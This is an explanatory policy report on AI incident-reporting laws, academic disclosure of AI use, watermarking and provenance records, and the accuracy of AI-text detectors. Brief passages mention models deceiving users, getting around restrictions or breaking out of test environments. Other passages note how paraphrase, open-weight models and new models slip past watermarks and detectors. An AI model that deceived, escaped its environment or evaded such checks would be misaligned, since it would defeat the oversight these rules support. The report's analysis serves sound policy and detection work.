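Illinois is the only state to require audits. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer still arranges the audit, and when polluting plants in Gujarat arranged their own audits, many auditors reported results that pleased their clients.

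The lack of leniency matters most once a deadline has passed. Suppose a safety manager in California discovers on day 40 that colleagues withheld an incident report due by day 15. Sending the report would give the attorney general proof of a violation, with no assurance of a lower fine. The company may well decide to say nothing. Both California and New York let developers amend filed reports, but that doesn't help a company that never filed one. A penalty reduction like the one in the US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy would give the company a reason to come forward.

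EU law comes closest to offering leniency for self-reporting. When authorities set a fine for breaking the AI Act's rules on AI systems, they must consider whether the company reported its own violation to them. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office can also close a case by making a company's promises to comply legally binding. A company can't know in advance how much it would save under either provision, so a cautious lawyer couldn't count on them.

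### What silence costs

If a developer thinks the authorities have a 10 percent chance of discovering a hidden incident, California's maximum penalty of $1 million amounts to an expected fine of $100,000. The European maximum is 3 percent of annual turnover, or €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, so the expected fine at the same odds is €30 million.

Even the full $1 million is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that could have to pay it. New York and Illinois raise the maximum to $3 million for later violations; Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois penalty. A developer that hid one incident from all three states would pay $3 million if each imposed its maximum for a first violation. At a 10 percent chance of detection, the expected penalty would be $300,000.

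Whether the fine is enough to make a company disclose depends on what disclosure would cost in staff time, legal advice, investigations or product delays. A company that gets caught bears these costs on top of the fine. If disclosure costs C, the fine is F and the chance of getting caught is p, staying silent costs p(F + C) on average. Disclosure is therefore cheaper only if p is greater than C/(F + C).

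The disclosure costs below are illustrative, and the table treats dollars and euros as equal:

| Cost of disclosure | Detection chance needed, $1 million penalty | $3 million penalty | €300 million penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (staff and lawyers) | 9% | 3% | 0.03% |
| 3 million (an investigation) | 75% | 50% | 1% |
| 50 million (a delayed product) | 98% | 94% | 14% |

At a 10 percent chance of detection, California's maximum penalty makes reporting cheaper than silence only if disclosure costs less than about $111,000. Disclosing a minor incident that officials file away might cost less than that, but disclosing one that led to an investigation would cost more. Under the European maximum, reporting would be cheaper than silence for disclosure costs of up to about €33 million.

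New York's original bill proposed higher penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. At the same 10 percent, those penalties would have made reporting worthwhile if disclosure cost up to $1.1 million for a first violation or $3.3 million for a later one.

The expected penalties are probably lower than these figures. The maximum applies only to the most severe violations, and detection doesn't automatically lead to a fine. Only the state attorney general can seek one, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts. The attorney general would have to show that the event met the definition, which would be hard for the fourth category. If the attorney general has an even chance of winning such a case, the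 expected penalty falls from $100,000 to $50,000. European authorities would presumably also reserve the full 3 percent for the worst offenders.

However, a company may fear the scandal of a cover-up much more than the fine. If getting caught would lose it $50 million more in business than prompt disclosure would, a 10% chance of getting caught gives silence an expected cost of $5 million before any penalty. Cruise's losses show how large the stakes can be, though they were only partly a punishment for misreporting. Fear of scandal encourages disclosure only when a company thinks someone might find out, and it can discourage disclosure if customers punish companies that report problems nearly as harshly as those that hide them.

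Europe can also penalize companies for obstructing an investigation. If a company refuses an inspection of a system the AI Office supervises, the office can impose periodic payments of up to 5 percent of the company's average daily turnover. For the company with €10 billion in annual turnover, that could be about €1.4 million a day, which is more than California's largest fine for hiding an incident.

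For AI-generated content, the cost of silence depends on who stays silent. The €300 million fine is a serious threat to a large tool maker that leaves out its marks, because anyone can test its output and it is very likely to get caught. For small businesses, the AI Act applies the lower of its two maximum fines, and the Omnibus extended this rule to somewhat larger companies. A freelance designer who earns €50,000 a year and passes off an AI deepfake as a real photograph therefore faces a fine of at most 3 percent of €50,000, or €1,500. With a 1 percent chance of detection, the expected penalty is at most €15, which is less than many clients would deduct from the price if they knew the image was AI-generated.

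### The case for narrow duties

Critics of broader laws argue that the burden of reporting can outweigh the value of the information. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the original RAISE Act, she wrote that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her amendments brought it closer to California's law. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, called the Illinois audit rules "all liability and no standards", as Gadget Review's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* reports. An auditor can't easily certify that a company followed good practice when there is no agreed definition of good practice.

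Having several laws adds to the burden. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a legal briefing, notes that New York's 72-hour deadline creates another state standard, while the Trump administration wants a single federal law. The state laws share a definition, and both California and New York can let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule, though in New York they must also send the state copies of their reports. But a national company will usually have to work to the shortest deadline, and its engineers are busiest containing the problem in the first 72 hours.

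The required report is short, so writing it can't be a great burden. Most of the burden is in establishing what happened. Arnold and Llerena suggest asking for a simple notice first and a thorough report once the company has resolved the incident. They would also let companies combine and anonymize some reports, so that a company isn't punished for looking hard for problems.

Developers also have good reasons to protect some details. A report on how a model broke out of its test environment might help others do the same, and a full description of a new training method could be valuable to a competitor. This is a better argument for keeping reports confidential than for not requiring them. Still, a report could leak from any agency that holds it, and from 2027 developers may have to report a single incident to four offices in three states.

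The strongest practical worry about a broad duty to report is that it would make the important reports hard to find. Suppose a law required developers to report every instance of a model deceiving its users or getting around a restriction, and this produced 20,000 reports a year, of which 20 mattered. An official who spent 15 minutes on each would need 5,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. With only one useful report in every 1,000, even a conscientious official would probably start to skim.

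Larger fines can make over-reporting worse. The economist Előd Takáts showed in a 2011 model of money-laundering rules that banks facing very high fines for missing a suspicious transaction will report too many harmless ones, which makes the reports less informative. A developer facing a €300 million fine and an unclear definition would have the same incentive to over-report. American penalties are so low that silence seems much more likely there than over-reporting.

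A narrow definition prevents a flood of reports, but the states' definition is very narrow. Arnold and Llerena observe that if companies report only events with massive damage or loss of life, governments will learn little they didn't already know. The first three categories do include single injuries, which governments might not otherwise hear about, but none of them covers a near miss. According to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, California still has to decide how to sort incident information, which suggests another way to handle the volume of reports. The state could require immediate notice of a few kinds of severe event and periodic counts of the rest, and officials could ask for details when a count looked unusual.

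A narrow law may also be easier to pass. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader Californian bill in 2024. SB 53 passed in its narrowed form, with the support of Anthropic, one of the developers it regulates. A stricter bill might not have become law, and then it would have produced no reports.

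## How often do people declare AI-generated content when told to?

Academic publishing is a good place to measure disclosure because most journals require it and researchers can estimate AI use from the published text. In a 2026 *PNAS* study, He and Bu collected the policies of 5,114 leading journals as of January 2025. They found that 3,556 required authors to disclose AI use, 1,529 didn't mention it, 27 banned it and two allowed it without disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more required disclosure.

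He and Bu then estimated AI use in 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. AI use rose sharply from 2023, with no significant difference between journals with and without an AI policy. This isn't strong evidence that the policies failed, since nearly all of them permit AI and ask only for disclosure, so an author can comply without using less AI. He and Bu also didn't know when each journal had introduced its policy, so some papers in the policy group may predate it.

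The number of disclosures is a better test. He and Bu found 76 in 75,172 papers, or about one in 1,000, though the rate rose from 0.01 percent in early 2023 to 0.43 percent in early 2025. Two-thirds of the disclosures came from journals with a policy, and about 70 percent of all the journals had one. The two shares would be roughly equal if the policies made no difference to disclosure either, although journals with a policy may not have published as many papers per journal as those without one, or may have published more.

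### How word counts reveal AI use

Language models use some words much more often than human authors do, so He and Bu counted the adjectives in large groups of abstracts. They then calculated what mixture of human and AI writing would best explain the counts.

Suppose "pivotal" makes up 1 in 1,000 adjectives in human-written abstracts and 9 in 1,000 in AI-written ones. If the word makes up 3 in 1,000 adjectives in a journal's recent abstracts, the best guess is that a quarter of the writing came from AI, because three-quarters of 1 plus a quarter of 9 is 3. The real calculation does this for many adjectives at once.

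Such counts reveal little about a single paper, because some people like the word "pivotal" and a chatbot can write an abstract without it. They also don't show how many authors had something to declare, because the example would look the same whether a quarter of the authors had AI write everything or all of them had AI write a quarter of their text.

He and Bu checked their results with three other methods, including a commercial detector, software that estimates from the text alone whether AI produced it. All three showed a similar upward trend, but the level of use is harder to establish. Their ratio of 40 to 1 between apparent use and disclosure implies that AI use was about 17 percent in early 2025. A newer word-count study by Holzwarth and colleagues, summarized in Monnerat's *Almost every biomedical paper now uses AI* (2026), found signs of AI in 77 percent of open-access biomedical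 papers from 2025 and in 89 percent of those from December. With 77 percent instead of 17, He and Bu's ratio would be about 180 to 1. The two studies covered different papers, so this comparison only roughly indicates how much the ratio depends on the estimate of use.

He and Bu probably missed some disclosures too, because they searched the methods and acknowledgments sections, and at some journals the statement goes just before the references or in the cover letter. Rates for single fields are higher. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* reports statements in 51 of 2,046 articles (2.5 percent), and *Lexical Diffusion* reports them in 28 of 633 articles in an eye-research journal (4.4 percent). Both rates are still far below all the estimates of use.

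### Asking every author on the submission form

In April 2024 BMJ Group, a medical publisher, began requiring authors to answer a question about AI use when they submit a manuscript. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, covers 25,114 manuscripts sent to 49 BMJ Group journals by that November. Authors said they had used AI for 1,431 manuscripts, or 5.7 percent. The rate rose from 4.5 percent in April to 7.3 percent in October, according to MedPage Today's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026). At 13 journals of the JAMA Network, another medical publisher that asks every author, the rate rose from 1.7 percent in August 2023 to 6 percent in October 2025.

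The average BMJ rate is 13 times the highest rate that He and Bu found. A direct question is a plausible reason for the difference, because authors can't overlook it or leave it unanswered. But neither publisher compared authors who got the question with similar authors who didn't.

Data from *JAMA Network Open* allow a rough comparison between declarations on the journal's submission form and those in published acknowledgments. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, reports that 4.1 percent of authors declared AI use on the form between September 2023 and May 2025. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) searched the acknowledgments of 7,251 articles in the same journal and found that only 15, or 0.2 percent, mentioned AI help with writing. The sample goes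 back to January 2022, before the journal started asking about AI use, but even if all 15 articles appeared after it started, the rate would be only about 0.4 percent, a tenth of the rate on the form.

The form doesn't account for all of this tenfold gap. It also covers data analysis and other uses that Wolfrath and colleagues left out, but this explains only a modest part, because most declared uses across the network involved language or drafting. Manuscripts with a declaration were also more likely to be rejected or withdrawn before review, and those never became articles in the journal. A direct question probably does raise disclosure several times over, but many of the answers seem to stay with the editors and never reach readers.

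BMJ Group asked authors about AI use throughout 2024, so the question can't explain why disclosure rose during the year. The disclosure rate grew by about 60 percent in six months. If AI use grew by as much, authors who used AI were no more likely to declare it in October than in April.

In surveys, between 28 and 76 percent of researchers say they have used AI in their research. The preprint of the BMJ study, *Authors self-disclosed use of artificial intelligence in research submissions*, therefore concludes that mandatory questions "may have only limited value". The surveys somewhat overstate the gap between use and disclosure, because a researcher who has used AI at some point may not have used it for the manuscript they submitted.

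### Authors' answers and a detector's results

The American Association for Cancer Research has the most useful data because it can compare declared with estimated AI use in the same journals. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran a detector on manuscripts submitted to the association's 10 journals. In 2024 it flagged 23 percent of abstracts. The association requires authors to disclose AI use, but fewer than 25 percent did so, according to a *Nature* report quoted in Price's *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (2025).

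In the first half of 2025, the detector flagged the abstracts of 36 percent of 7,177 manuscripts, while authors disclosed AI use for only 9 percent. Even if every manuscript with a disclosure was among those flagged, about 1,940 of the roughly 2,580 flagged manuscripts had none.

False alarms are unlikely to explain this. The detector wrongly flagged 0.22 percent of abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, a rate that would produce about 16 false alarms among the 7,177. It probably also missed some lightly edited abstracts and papers where authors used AI only outside the abstract, so the true share of AI users who disclosed may be well below a quarter.

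At least three-quarters of the required disclosures were therefore missing. That is worse than the 55 percent misreporting rate for American income that third parties rarely report, and closer to the noncompliance with the Bavarian church tax, which about 20 percent of members paid in full when nobody checked.

### The exception in computer science

Computer scientists disclose much more often. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* found AI disclosure statements in 64 percent of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and in 40 percent of papers accepted by EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference.

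| Where authors could disclose | Period | Share that did |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers in leading journals, all fields | Since 2023 | 0.1% |
| Published articles in *JAMA Network Open* | January 2022 to March 2025 | 0.2% |
| Submissions to 13 JAMA Network journals | August 2023 to October 2025 | 3.3% |
| Submissions to 49 BMJ Group journals | April to November 2024 | 5.7% |
| Submissions to 10 cancer journals | January to June 2025 | 9% |
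| Papers accepted by EMNLP | 2025 | 40% |
| Papers submitted to ICLR | 2026 conference | 64% |

Asking authors directly whether they used AI can't be the main reason for the high disclosure rates at the bottom of the table. ICLR encouraged authors to write a separate section about their AI use, and its rate was higher than that of EMNLP, which had a checklist where authors could disclose it. Computer scientists use AI a lot and tend to be more open about it, so they probably have less to fear from disclosing it. The ICLR papers are also among the most recent.

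A reader who sees one of these disclosures will usually learn only that AI edited the text. Of the ICLR statements, 96.5 percent mentioned editing and 2.1 percent mentioned synthetic data. Yet in a survey of 109 computer scientists for the same study, respondents thought disclosure most necessary when AI had generated synthetic data, and much less necessary when it had edited the text. This doesn't prove that authors hid the more important uses, because editing is surely far more common.

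*AI Disclosure Without Accountability* (2026), a small review of 80 papers from several fields, found AI disclosures in 14 of them. Eight of the disclosures were vague acknowledgments, and only one included enough documentation to partly reconstruct what the AI had done.

### Peer reviewers

Journals also ask peer reviewers whether they used AI. Perlis and colleagues found the highest rate at *JAMA Network Open*, where 0.9 percent of reviewers said yes. In the cancer journals, the detector flagged 4.8 percent of reviewers' comments in 2024. *More than half of researchers now use AI for peer review* summarizes a survey of about 1,600 academics, over half of whom had used AI for reviewing at least once.

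These figures come from different groups, and reviewers have an additional reason not to disclose AI use. Perlis and colleagues suggest that reviewers rarely disclosed it because the journals' guidance forbids it. A reviewer who discloses AI use may be admitting to a violation, whereas an author who says a chatbot corrected the grammar usually isn't.

The cancer journals banned AI in reviewing in late 2023. The number of flagged reviews then fell from 46 to 34 in one quarter before it began to rise again. The ban, which nobody enforces, seems to have had a small and temporary effect.

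### Where editing begins

Oxford University Press' *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (2026) describes a survey of more than 2,600 researchers, 74 percent of whom were unclear about what they had to declare. Only 36 percent kept records of their AI use, so many of the others would struggle to give an accurate account months later. One respondent, unsure what to disclose, tried to make any AI use undetectable.

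Many journals require disclosure when authors use AI to "create, review, revise, or edit" text, but not when they use it to check grammar and spelling. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, considers this distinction unclear. An author might ask a chatbot only to correct a paragraph's grammar and get back a version in which two sentences have changed places and "may cause" has become "causes", which alters a scientific claim.

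Some researchers make up their own rules about what to declare. In The Scholarly Kitchen, Avi Staiman, who runs an editing company for academics, describes a researcher who doesn't report using AI for tasks he could have done himself. By that standard, an expert could have a chatbot draft a whole paper and declare nothing. Staiman adds that software companies now build AI into search, email and word processors so smoothly that authors may not realize they are using it.

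*Author AI Disclosure in JAMA Network Journal Submissions*, the JAMA Network study team's reply to a reader, also suggests that authors disagree about which AI uses they should disclose. But confusion can't explain all the missing disclosures. According to Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026), nearly half of the journal authors in the Oxford University Press survey admitted that they don't acknowledge the full extent of their AI use, so many of them evidently knew that they were leaving something out.

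### Whether disclosure costs trust

In the same survey, 44 percent worried that disclosing AI use would make others think less of their work. Experiments support this fear. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) concluded that people who disclose AI use are trusted less. This agrees with Niszczota and Conway's experiment on researchers who delegated work to a language model.

Later results are more mixed. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* describes a 2026 study in which Akpinar and colleagues showed people research summaries with different statements about who had written them. Readers rated summaries labeled as human-written and AI-edited the clearest, and those labeled as entirely AI-written the lowest for quality and trust. When there was no statement, readers speculated about where the text came from, and they trusted the text more when one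 was added.

AI systems now review papers too, so their reactions to disclosure may begin to matter. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found no penalty when authors disclosed AI assistance. Some AI reviewers gave lower marks to papers that disclosed that an AI agent had run the experiments under the authors' review, and all of them gave lower marks to papers that disclosed that AI had done all the work.

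The penalty therefore seems to depend on how much authors delegate to AI. Authors may lose nothing by disclosing that AI polished a few sentences, but those who had it write most of the paper have more to lose, and can avoid most of the penalty by calling it editing. If many do this, journals will receive the least accurate statements about the papers where AI contributed most.

It is unclear whether editors penalize disclosure. In the JAMA Network, manuscripts that disclosed AI use were more likely to be rejected before review. But the cancer journals also rejected many more manuscripts with AI-generated text at this stage, and most of those had no disclosure, so perhaps weaker papers are more likely to involve AI.

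A disclosure that AI translated the paper tells reviewers that the author probably isn't a native English speaker, which could prejudice them. Matsubara notes that an author with important data and awkward English might also worry about seeming careless for not using AI. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* proposes that journals hide statements about language help from reviewers until they have finished their reviews.

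### What authors risk by staying silent

Even a small penalty for disclosure can make silence the better choice when discovery is unlikely. Suppose a paper has a 30 percent chance of acceptance, and disclosing AI use would reduce that to 28 percent. If the journal rejects every paper in which it discovers undeclared AI use, an author who cares only about acceptance does better by staying silent unless the chance of discovery is above about 7 percent. A misconduct finding would harm the author more than one rejection, so the threshold could be lower. But most journals take authors at their word. "We simply have to trust authors to be honest," Roy Perlis, who led the JAMA Network study, told MedPage Today.

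NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, checked authors' statements about AI use in position papers, which argue for a view. Its rules allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes to the text, and authors had to state how they had used it. The organizers ran a detector on 969 submissions. Based on the results, they rejected 178 and asked for evidence, such as earlier drafts, that AI use in another 123 had complied with the rules.

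In 22 of the rejections, the detector had flagged at least half of the text, and the authors had either denied using AI or not declared it. A paper with 60 percent of its text flagged could stay in the review process if its authors had declared AI use, but not if they had denied it. This works like leniency, because a partial admission protected authors from rejection. The policy can't have encouraged honesty that year, since the organizers announced the thresholds only after the papers were submitted. If they keep it, future authors will have a good reason to declare some AI use, though not necessarily all of it.

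### Clearer rules, or none

Some researchers and publishers think clearer rules would do more good than policing. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* proposes requiring authors to disclose when AI generated synthetic data, developed theories or proposed hypotheses. It recommends disclosing help with code or drafting, and makes disclosing language editing optional. Authors would fill in a standard statement that also lists which of the tasks that require disclosure they did *not* use AI for, so omitting a use of AI would mean making a false statement.

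Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville, also wants clearer rules, but stricter ones. Glynn told Bradford in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* that journals should stop exempting "light editing", because nobody can say where light editing ends. Glynn compares undisclosed AI use to an undisclosed conflict of interest and calls it a lie.

Either rule would be easier to follow than the current ones. Editors would learn more from a task list, because they wouldn't have to search through thousands of statements about grammar for the few about AI use that affects the results. Glynn's rule allows fewer excuses, but almost everyone who uses a modern word processor would have to make a declaration.

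Staiman opposes detectors, which he considers unreliable, and wants publishers to say openly whether AI use will affect their decisions. That could reassure honest authors if they believe it. Publishers can both clarify their rules and enforce them. Clear rules won't stop deliberate concealment, but they make enforcement fairer, because it is hard to punish someone for misunderstanding a rule that three-quarters of researchers find unclear. A journal could measure the benefit of clarity with little effort by showing half its authors, chosen at random, a task list instead of its usual question.

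Others think requiring disclosure has become pointless. One reader of Staiman's article called the requirement "a lost cause" and wanted journals to judge papers on quality alone. Staiman writes that for early adopters, documenting AI use is becoming like documenting Google searches. If 89 percent of papers involve AI, readers learn almost nothing from a statement that an author used it.

This is a good argument against a yes-or-no question, at least in biomedicine. But AI use isn't equally common everywhere. According to Monnerat's summary, Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI in 85 percent of the 2025 papers whose first authors were in South Korea, and in 28 percent of those from Britain. More importantly, readers may still want to know whether AI corrected the spelling or chose the hypothesis. *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (Trattner, 2026)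 argues that researchers should keep a short record, while they work, of which choices AI shaped. Such a record would be useful even if every researcher used AI, and an auditor could examine it. But researchers would write it themselves and could leave out whatever they didn't want to admit.

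## Can anyone check a declaration about AI-generated content?

Authors leave out most of the AI use that journals ask them to declare, so journals need a source other than the author to check a declaration. The AI tool could be one such source, since it can put a hidden watermark in its output or attach a provenance record to the file, much as an employer reports a worker's wages to the tax authority. A detector has less to go on because it can examine only the finished content. A platform can also label posts itself, without waiting for the uploader to declare anything.

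### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. SynthID-Text, the watermark that Google uses in its Gemini chatbot, changes only this draw. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe the procedure, which in its simplest form has three steps:

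1. The software combines the last four tokens with a secret key to produce a number called the seed.
2. The seed gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1. To anyone without the key, these scores look random.
3. The software draws two candidates using the model's probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score. If they tie, it picks one at random.

The full version repeats the last step as a knockout tournament, using a different set of scores in each round. Three rounds reduce eight candidates to one. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds.

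To check a text later, software with the key recalculates the scores of its tokens and averages them. Human writing should average about 0.5, because the writer knew nothing about the scores. In a one-round version, the winner of a draw between two different tokens scores 1 unless both candidates scored 0, which gives an average of 0.75. When both candidates are the same token, the draw has no effect and the average stays at 0.5. If that happens in half of the draws, the text should average about 0.625.

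A score of 0.625 is more convincing for a longer text. About one in 160 human texts of 100 tokens would score that high by chance, but only about one in three million human texts of 400 tokens would. Predictable text is also harder to mark, because when the model is nearly certain of the next word, as in a standard legal phrase, both candidates will usually be the same.

The watermark doesn't seem to make the writing worse. Google compared about 20 million Gemini responses with and without it, and the rates of positive and negative user feedback differed by no more than 0.02 percent, which could easily be chance.

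Editing or paraphrasing the text weakens the signal. How reliably the signal can be read also depends on the software. *TextSeal*, a 2026 paper on a rival watermark, found that a version of Google's reader that learns from examples got much worse on unfamiliar kinds of text, and so avoided using it.

A watermark also shows only that text came from a particular company's model. A paragraph that an author wrote and a chatbot corrected can carry the same mark as one the chatbot wrote from scratch, so authors who had a chatbot draft their text could still claim they used it only for editing.

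### Signed provenance records

Provenance records can contain more detail. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, produces the main standard for images, video and audio, and calls its records Content Credentials. According to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), a record can include the camera model, the editing software or the AI system that made the file.

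When an AI tool creates an image, it writes a short statement of how it did so and calculates a hash, a string of characters that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the image. The tool signs the statement and the hash with a private cryptographic key and attaches the result to the file. Anyone's software can then use the matching public key to confirm who signed the record, and recalculate the hash to confirm that the image hasn't changed. An editing program that supports the standard can add its own signed entry, so the record becomes a history of the file.

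CJID's *Can We Trust AI Labels?* explains that LinkedIn users can click a badge to see whether a file involved generative AI, which software or camera made it, when it was made, and which organization issued the record.

The signature proves who made the statement and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the statement was true, though a large AI company has little reason to lie about having made an image. The bigger problem is that the record accompanying the picture is easily lost. A file without a record could be a genuine photograph, an AI image whose record has disappeared, or an AI image that never had one.

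The marks are also hard to read. In August 2026, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, and the human rights organization WITNESS looked for public detection tools from 13 companies whose products generate images, video or audio. Seven didn't appear to have one. Only one of the tools they found recognized all the images made by its own company's AI. Someone with an image of unknown origin may have to try several companies' tools, and if none reports a match, they still won't know whether AI made it.

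Open-weight models leave a larger gap because anyone can download one and run it privately without marking its output. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing watermarks on these models is difficult, because no single company operates them. People may therefore generate a lot of content with these models without any third party reporting it.

### How a detector scores text

A detector needs no cooperation from the toolmaker. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) built several detectors using the usual method. For each one, they took 3,164 abstracts that the journal *PNAS* published before ChatGPT existed, paired each with an AI rewrite, and trained a small language model to tell the two kinds apart. The detector then gives any new abstract a score.

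Someone then has to decide how high a score counts as AI. Nakajima and Mizuno ran each detector on 30,925 human abstracts it had not seen and set the threshold so that it flagged 1 percent of them, or about 309 false alarms. A lower threshold would catch more AI text but also wrongly flag more human writing.

Commercial detectors usually divide long documents into pieces. Pangram, which the NeurIPS organizers used on position papers, splits a document into windows of roughly 250 to 350 words and flags each window it rates more than 75 percent likely to contain AI text. The document's score is the percentage of windows it flags. If it flags six windows out of ten, the score is 60 percent, even though those six windows may contain many sentences that a person wrote.

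The organizers worried about this and tried windows of about 100 words. The share of papers that scored at least 90 percent fell from 42.7 to 12.7 percent. But smaller windows give the detector less text to judge at a time. All ten test papers written by ChatGPT scored 100 percent with the normal windows, but only seven scored at least 90 percent with the smaller ones. NeurIPS chose the smaller windows anyway, accepting that the detector would miss some AI papers.

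### How often detectors are wrong

Some AI-text detectors deserve their bad reputation. In tests described in BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago research brief, open-source detectors misclassified up to 78 percent of human text. The best commercial detectors now very rarely flag human writing, but the share of AI writing they miss varies widely.

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) used documents from 24 public datasets, including essays, news and fiction. The research group Epoch AI compared human passages with AI passages written from a simple prompt or in imitation of a particular author. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested mathematical writing, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested web pages and non-English text. The streaming service Deezer gives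 error rates for its own AI-music detector in *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026).

| Material | Detector | Human items flagged | AI items missed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English documents of many kinds | Pangram 4.1 | 0 of 9,687 | 3% | Desai and colleagues |
| Blogs, fiction and science, simple prompt | Pangram 3.3.2 | 0 of 495 | 0% | Epoch AI |
| The same, imitating an author | Pangram 3.3.2 | 0 of 495 | 10% | Epoch AI |
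| Scientific abstracts rewritten by AI | Pangram 3.3.2 | 1 of 5,000 | 7% to 80%, depending on the AI model | Nakajima and Mizuno |
| Math-heavy science | Pangram 4 | 0.1% (set by the researchers) | 34% | *SnapJudge* |
| Web pages | Pangram 4 | 2 of 20,100 | 29% (non-English test texts) | *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* |
| Fully AI-generated music | Deezer's own | Under 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | Deezer |

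Other commercial detectors can mistake human writing for AI output more often. In Epoch AI's test, GPTZero also flagged none of the human passages, but Originality.ai flagged 4 percent overall and 10 percent of the fiction. The Washington Post wrote in 2025 that tools for detecting manipulated images and video had proved unreliable, and that social media platforms had not widely adopted them.

General-purpose AI models have recently become good detectors. Desai and colleagues gave them a document and asked who wrote it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97 percent of fully AI-written texts, as Pangram did, and flagged one of the 9,687 human documents. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly as accurate overall and cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram. These models also give reasons for their verdicts and quote the relevant passages, so an accused author would have specific points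 to answer.

AI use seems particularly hard to detect in scientific writing. Pangram missed 25 percent of the scientific passages in which AI imitated an author, but only 1 percent of the fiction. Among rewritten abstracts, it missed 45 percent in the health sciences and 27 percent in the social sciences, so a medical researcher who hides AI use may be less likely to be caught than a sociologist.

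New AI models cause many of the misses. When Nakajima and Mizuno trained a detector on the model it had to recognize, it typically caught 99.9 percent of the rewrites. When they trained it only on earlier models from the same company, it usually caught more than 85 percent, but the rate fell to 27 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 and to 4 percent for a Meta model released in August 2026. The vocabulary of these two models also differed the most from that of their predecessors.

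A journal can't solve this just by using more detectors. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23, one for each model they studied, and flagged an abstract if any detector did. This caught nearly all the AI rewrites but also flagged 12 percent of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged under 1 percent of human abstracts but missed a third of the newest model's rewrites. Measured error rates may also become outdated within months.

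### Edited and mixed text

Most authors who declare AI use say that it edited their text, and detectors are least informative about this kind of use. *MixDetect* (2026) points out that conventional detectors distinguish human from AI text and can't measure how much AI changed. Some newer detectors can also label a text "mixed", but this brings more false alarms. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran two commercial detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT. Both rarely labeled an essay AI-written, but their false positive rates rose considerably when "mixed" verdicts counted as AI use. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when low-confidence verdicts also counted.

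NeurIPS tested Pangram on ten passages from older papers. Pangram never flagged a passage that an AI model had only proofread or lightly edited, but it flagged passages that the model had written from a one-sentence plan. It also didn't flag passages when AI had completed 20 percent or less of the text. These results suit a rule that permits light editing, but ten passages are too few to show that an honest author won't be wrongly flagged.

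Desai and colleagues used a much stricter definition, under which any text that had passed through an AI model counted as AI prose. In some of their documents, the AI had changed only about 2 percent of the words. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, labeled 81 percent of these correctly. Many journals would not want a declaration for so small a change, so missing one of these texts isn't always a failure.

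They also asked the models who had come up with a document's ideas, which many editors would care about more than who had polished the sentences. Fable 5.2 was right about 97 percent of the time in a sample of 860 documents. But the leading models' accuracy ranged from 30 to 98 percent on texts that people had written in their own words from an AI's ideas. These texts were stories, so an editor can't assume the method would reveal who chose a paper's hypothesis.

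Human editing can also change detector scores. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 documents before and after professional editing and found that editing raised some detectors' scores and lowered others'. If an author pays a copyeditor to improve her English, her paper could therefore look more AI-generated to one journal and less so to another.

### What a flag proves

Suppose a journal receives 10,000 papers, AI wrote 20 percent of them, and authors declare the AI use in 5 percent of those. That leaves 1,900 undeclared AI papers and 8,000 human ones. A detector with 90 percent sensitivity and a 1 percent false positive rate flags 1,710 of the undeclared AI papers and 80 of the human ones. About one in 22 of these flagged papers was written by a human.

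If AI wrote only 1 percent of the papers, the same detector would flag about 86 of the 95 undeclared AI papers and 99 of the 9,900 human papers. More than half of the flagged authors would be innocent even though the detector is as accurate as before, so a flag is much weaker evidence when AI use is rare.

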